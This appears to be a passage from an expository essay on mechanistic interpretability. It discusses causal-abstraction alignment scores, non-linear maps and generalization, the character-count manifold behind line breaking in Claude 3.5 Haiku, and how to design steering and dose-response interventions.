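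The score can also reveal the opposite error, a variable that is too coarse. *Interpretability at Scale* contains no such case, but a variable that recorded only whether the mid-point exceeded 5 dollars would have the same defect as total cholesterol, because it would group bounds that require different answers for the same price.

| What the network computes | Expected score for the hypothesis |
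|---|---|
| The hypothesized variable, in a subspace the search can find | High |
| A coarser variable with the same effect on the answer | Equally high |
| A finer variable whose extra detail changes the answer | Reduced |
| The variable, but at another token or in a form the search cannot find | Low |
| No such variable | Low |

A low score is ambiguous too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search does not prove that a variable is absent. Their search for the bounds covered only tokens from the price onwards, plus the token just before it as a control. The bounds appear earlier in the prompt, and later tokens can use the activations there directly. Alpaca might therefore represent the bounds at those earlier tokens and never copy them to the ones the researchers examined.

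Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to diagnose middling scores. They check which pairs of inputs pass the test in both directions, then look for large groups of inputs in which almost every pair passes. In one example, they trained a small language model to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃,

where each of the three inputs is true half the time. A subspace in an early position scored about 0.78 as a representation of the output, o₅. When they sorted the inputs, the largest group consisted mostly of cases where "o₁ and o₂" was false. In those cases o₅ is simply equal to o₃, so a subspace that encodes only o₃ passes as the whole output.

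We can check this explanation by calculating the score for a subspace that encodes only o₃. After a substitution, the output is true if "o₁ and o₂" is true in the base or o₃ is true in the source. This matches the source's output with probability

3/4 × 7/8 + 1/4 × 5/8 = 0.81,

close to the observed 0.78. The middling score came from a hypothesis that combined two variables into one, and Li and colleagues recovered the full formula by separating them and repeating the procedure.

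They also studied how the model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves one item from a list of ten groups. The hypothesis that it uses the group's position succeeded for only 24% of pairs overall, but it worked well for groups near the beginning and end of the list. Sorting the price pairs in the same way might show whether the 0.72 for Bracket Identity comes from particular prompts. Sorting them would not distinguish the yes-or-no comparison from the margin, because those two hypotheses succeed and fail on exactly the same pairs.

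### Maps flexible enough to align anything

Distributed alignment search considers only linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this limit. They allow any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates between runs. They prove that some such map aligns any algorithm with any network perfectly, if:

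- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends;
- different inputs always produce different activation vectors in every layer;
- every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables; and
- the network gives the correct answers for the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own vector, so the map can identify the input, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store that value in a coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the coordinates back into a vector from which the later layers produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

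Under these assumptions, a suitable map would also give Bracket Identity a perfect score on the prompts that Alpaca answers correctly. The yes-or-no variables' higher scores therefore depend on allowing only linear maps. Franklin-Hall had similarly objected to Woodward that someone can always construct a strange variable that meets the standard. Here the variable can look ordinary even though the map that connects it to the activations is strange.

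The experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one task, the network was given two pairs of objects and had to answer yes if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. The score for a variable recording whether the first pair is equal fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible maps. Even networks with random weights scored over 80% for an algorithm that checks both pairs.

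In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesized variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Flexible maps reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on fully trained models.

By contrast, the most detailed variable in these experiments, a copy of the first object in the matching task, scored near 50% with every kind of map, although a perfect map should exist. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, because further tests suggested that the network did encode the object. Like the bounds in the price task, this variable is a detailed copy of part of the input, so its low score is another reason not to treat a failed search as proof that a variable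 is absent.

### Whether the alignment has to predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the approach still has value despite the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. Even a contrived map lets a researcher, at least in principle, control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. They therefore accept that implementation in this minimal sense is easy, but deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

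They argue that the difference is generalization. Researchers rarely want to explain only the inputs they have already tested. If a network uses a rule for comparing prices, it should apply the same rule when the prompt gives the price in another currency. A map that works like a lookup table gives no reason to expect this. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the argument, since the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences.

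Geiger and colleagues also mention that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the maps by training. This difficulty seems limited to detailed variables, such as the copy of the first object, since flexible maps reached near-perfect scores for several other variables. It is therefore safer to rely on generalization than on contrived maps being too hard to learn.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this connection on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using linear subspaces for the two price comparisons. The model correctly answered 96% of ordinary price questions, 91% of those with a changed currency format, and 80% of those with added typing errors.

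The researchers used the comparisons to predict which answers would be wrong. One method copies the variables from a new prompt into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the results don't match the rule, the model has probably failed to compute the variables for the new prompt. The researchers measured how often a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. With a new currency format, the copying method scored 0.86, while the best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.63.

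Another method trains a small classifier to read each comparison's value from its subspace and treats low certainty as a sign of error. It scored 0.89 on ordinary prompts, 0.78 with new currency formats and 0.87 with typing errors. (For typing errors, a probe of the last token in the prompt was almost as good, at 0.84.)

If Huang and colleagues had kept only "yes" or "no" for each comparison, they would have lost the certainty information that helped predict errors. A yes-or-no variable may be enough to explain the model's answer, but explaining why some answers are wrong requires a graded one. However, the classifier's certainty doesn't necessarily reflect the margin between the price and the bound, since an unusual prompt can also lower it.

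### Testing the level of description

Much of the work in 2026 still uses linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model adds numbers, obtains each feature's value by projecting the activations onto a line. A linear feature can be graded, but the projection may miss part of a quantity that a model represents along a curve. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead starts with a correct high-level description and works out which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to keep it correct.

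Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way, without having to propose an algorithm. They treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether they can tell from a variant's activations which network it came from.

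The method was tested on 600 networks that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sort the list and others count duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method compares activations linearly, so it still depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

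Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. For the price task, a researcher could take two prompts that share bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 dollars but have prices of 2.60 and 7.00. Both prices are above the lower bound, by 0.10 and 4.50 dollars. The researcher would copy the lower-bound subspace from one run into the other and measure the model's probability of "Yes". If that probability changed, the yes-or-no comparison would be too coarse to explain the change, even if the answer stayed the same.

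## A character count inside a model that breaks lines

The price experiment could not distinguish a yes-or-no comparison from a graded margin, because both hypotheses predicted the same answers. A better test case is a quantity that researchers can change in small steps. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied one such quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model: the number of characters on the current line of text.

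### When the next word does not fit

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a newline, the character that starts a new line, whenever the next word would go past the limit. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens, and these numbers don't indicate how many characters each token contains.

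To make test texts, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and then broke it into lines at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At a width of 40, the Gettysburg Address begins with the line "Four score and seven years ago our". That line has 34 characters, and adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42. The prompt doesn't include the width, so Haiku has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width tested.

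In the researchers' main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the next word were "tin" instead, it would fit.

### Ten features along a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and the count corresponds to a position along it. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Unlike the octagon sum, the count is not a position along one direction, even though a linear probe can predict it very accurately from these activations (R² = 0.985).

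The researchers first noticed the count through discrete features, using a sparse dictionary, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ten of these features respond to the count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

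A curve that bends through six dimensions can store 150 counts and keep neighbouring ones distinct without very large activations. On a straight line, either high counts would need enormous activations or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimated count and the vector's length as its confidence in that estimate. Doubling the vector for 35 characters would therefore mean more confidence in 35, not a count of 70. In the stop-sign classifier, by contrast, doubling both activations doubles the sum.

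The number of discrete features that cover a curve may depend on the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that a dictionary can slightly reduce its error by dividing a curve among more and more features. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, although some features split according to the width of the line. Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that dictionaries often mix features that each cover a short stretch of a curve with features that jointly span the whole space containing it. A researcher who looks at one feature at a time can then miss the curve.

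### Comparing the count with the width and the next word

Haiku builds the count with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads in the first layer make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters each, and adjust it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. A similar process records the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it.

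Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width. Each one transforms their curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds most strongly when a particular number of characters remain. This works at any width. It would not be possible if the count lay along a single direction, because a linear transformation can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shrink a line.

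A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter.

Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. In 91% of comparisons, it ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't. Some errors arose because Haiku had guessed the wrong next word.

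The dictionary also contains features for this last step. Break predictors are active only if the most likely next token is too long to fit on the line. Break suppressors are active if that token barely fits, and they make a newline less likely.

### Changing the count without changing the text

To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's subspace from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

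They then changed the count in the aluminum example. Where μ₄₂ is the average activation vector for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c, the new vector was

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

This moves the vector to another place on the curve but keeps everything else specific to this prompt. The researchers tried a range of counts, making the change in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. The number of characters remaining passed the same two tests, with a two-dimensional subspace.

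Another experiment altered the text but not the length of the line. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt, attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attended to "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted a newline. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from its original 0.79 but left it the most likely token. A few, mostly from computer code, lowered it much more. The prediction therefore depends on Haiku's estimate of the count, which can be wrong.

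In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. They found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places newlines.

### Width 40, 35 characters used, 6 needed

Suppose the line width is 40 characters and the current line has 35. The next word is "seven", which needs 6 characters with its space. Only 5 remain, so the model breaks the line. Assume for now that the model makes no errors. The candidate causes of the break are the exact count, the active discrete feature, the number of characters remaining, and the fact that the next word does not fit. The discrete feature in this example is active from about 20 to 45 characters, a range that Gurnee and colleagues report for some of Haiku's features.

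| Case | Count | Feature for 20–45 | Characters remaining | Next word fits | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | Active | 5 | No | Yes |
| One more character used | 36 | Active | 4 | No | Yes |
| Ten fewer characters used | 25 | Active | 15 | Yes | No |
| Width of 60 | 35 | Active | 25 | Yes | No |
| Next word needs 4 characters | 35 | Active | 5 | Yes | No |
| Width of 55, 50 characters used | 50 | Inactive | 5 | No | Yes |

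All four candidates meet Woodward's minimal condition, since some change to each would prevent the break. But only the last, whether the word fits, matches the outcome in every row. Once we fix its value, no further change to the count, the width or the word affects whether the line breaks. This variable is also the coarsest with determinate effects, so it is proportional by Fang and Zhang's definition.

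The exact count is too specific because the line would also break at 36. It also leaves out the line width and the next word. The discrete feature is worse because, at a width of 40, it stays active when the count falls from 35 to 25, even though the line no longer breaks. The number of characters remaining combines the count with the width but still leaves out the length of the next word.

These differences appear only when the width or the next word varies. In a single prompt both are fixed, so "at least 35 characters used", "at most 5 characters remaining" and "the next word does not fit" are true in the same cases. Varying the count on one prompt, as in the aluminum example, therefore cannot show which description is right. To separate them, a researcher could raise the represented count and the represented width by 5 each. If the model responds to the characters remaining, its prediction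 should stay the same.

The count still helps explain how the model reaches its prediction. The model computes the count before it makes the comparison with the next word, and by Yablo's rule an earlier state and a later one compete only if one is part of the other. An explanation of why the word does not fit has to mention the count, the width and the word.

### From the break to its probability

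A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher may want to explain how likely the break was. Suppose the probability depends on the overrun, the number of characters by which the next word would exceed the width:

d = count + length of next word − width.

In the example, d = 35 + 6 − 40 = 1. For illustration, let the probability of a break be

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − 0.5)).

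The table keeps the width at 40 and the word at 6 characters.

| Count | Characters remaining | Overrun | Next word fits | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 7 | −1 | Yes | 18% |
| 34 | 6 | 0 | Yes | 38% |
| 35 | 5 | 1 | No | 62% |
| 36 | 4 | 2 | No | 82% |
| 38 | 2 | 4 | No | 97% |

"The next word does not fit" is now too coarse, because it is true at counts of both 35 and 38, while the probability of a line break rises from 62% to 97% between them. The proportional variable is the overrun, the number of characters by which the next word would exceed the line width. A width of 60, a count of 53 and a word of 8 characters also give an overrun of 1, and so the same 62%. The number of characters remaining on the line would do equally well if the next word never changed, but not when it varies.

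Whether Haiku follows a rule like this is an empirical question. Break suppressors give some reason to expect gradation, because they respond to words that barely fit but not to words that fit easily. Imprecision in the model's count could also blur the cut-off. Probes of the early layers were typically wrong by about five characters, although later layers make the estimate more precise.

The overrun of the most likely next word may also not be sufficient for the newline's probability, since more than one next word is usually possible. Suppose "seven", which is too long for the line, has a probability of 60% and "two", which would fit, has 40%. A model could give the newline the combined probability of all the words that are too long, here 60%. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that Haiku does this. Its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same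 text without newlines. They did not study how it handles several plausible words of different lengths.

### What a dose-response curve has to include

A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the size of an intervention. Here the dose is the character count that the researcher puts into the activations, and the response is the probability of a newline. To test whether the cause is graded, the researcher needs several doses on the same side of the cut-off, such as 35, 36 and 38 characters. If the model uses only the fact that the word does not fit, the curve will be flat across those doses. Comparing only 25 and 35 would not be enough, because the probability should rise between them whether the model uses that fact or the size of the overrun.

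Averaging over prompts can create a slope that no individual prompt has. At a width of 40, words of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 characters cause breaks once the count reaches 37, 36, 35, 34 and 33 respectively. Even if every break were all or nothing, the average across five such prompts would rise by 20 percentage points per character. Plotting each prompt separately, or lining the prompts up by their overrun, avoids this problem.

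Many experiments use steering, which adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a number called the steering strength, to the model's activations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that researchers usually choose this number by trial and error. Too little has no real effect, and too much damages the model's output. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures strength relative to the typical size of the model's activations. It also plots how readily a model says yes and how well it distinguishes the cases where it should. A change in the first is easier to interpret if the second stays constant. In one of the sixteen models, no strength met that requirement.

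A dose should also be a value that the model could have reached without intervention. The averages used to change Haiku's count are close to real activations, but only some counts are realistic for a given line width. If the width is 40 characters, a count of 60 would never occur, because the line would already have broken. An interchange intervention can have the same problem, since a value copied from a real input may not fit the rest of the vector.

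Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods move activations away from the model's natural range. This can be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a quantity, an unusual positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one, and a researcher may want to try unusual values to confirm that only the sign matters. But if later layers respond to the size of a graded quantity, an unusual value can have a different effect.

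In a small network they built, adding the average difference between two classes changed the answer as intended. But in one of the two cases, the change came entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. The experiment would seem to confirm a hypothesis about the network's normal mechanism, even though the edit worked through a different one. The same edit could also look safe in one context and produce a third answer in another. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural range and repeating the intervention in different contexts. When they added a penalty for unnatural activations to the search that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, the activations became more natural and accuracy did not fall.

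### Moving along a curve or a straight line

Steering a curved representation in a fixed direction soon moves it outside its natural range. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, and it represents no day. Moving around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

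In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's natural output probabilities. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from natural ones.

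| Task | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far along the straight line as along the curve. Along the curve, probability moved steadily through neighbouring answers, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer. A dose-response curve measured along the straight line could therefore show a sudden jump even if the model represents the quantity smoothly.

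The researchers also worked backward, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the fitted curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were, although the match for ages was only moderate (R² = 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line). This makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient summary of the activations.

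Straight-line steering can also change a second variable. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the same average and spread. They then steered towards the activations for 700 to move the predicted average from 300 to 500. Steering along a straight line brought the average to 500 but made the spread much too large, while steering along the curve of activations largely preserved the spread. Straight-line steering is therefore a poor intervention on the average, because any effect on later behaviour might come from the change in spread.

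*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies models that generate images from text, defines a dose that works for both kinds of path. If z is the current position on a path and γ(z) is the activation vector there, a dose of α adds

γ(z + α) − γ(z).

On a straight path, where γ(z) = c + zw, the added vector is always αw, as in ordinary steering, but on a curve it depends on the starting point. The same dose can then correspond to five more characters whether the line already has 10 or 30, provided that z is measured in characters.

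Curved paths take more work to find, and the benefit varies. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the largest improvements where activations curve strongly, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the correct order of the days, months, letters and ages before they fitted their curves, but nobody has an equivalent list of values for something like flattery or refusal.

They suggest that position on a curve fitted to natural activations could be the right kind of variable for causal analysis. Requiring this would help exclude the contrived maps that Sutter and colleagues used to align almost any algorithm with any network. But the language-model experiments accompanying this suggestion changed only quantities that the model was about to output, such as the day. The character count is a harder case because Haiku never outputs it. The count's effect on the newline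 depends on the line width and the next word, so moving smoothly along the curve can still change the prediction abruptly.
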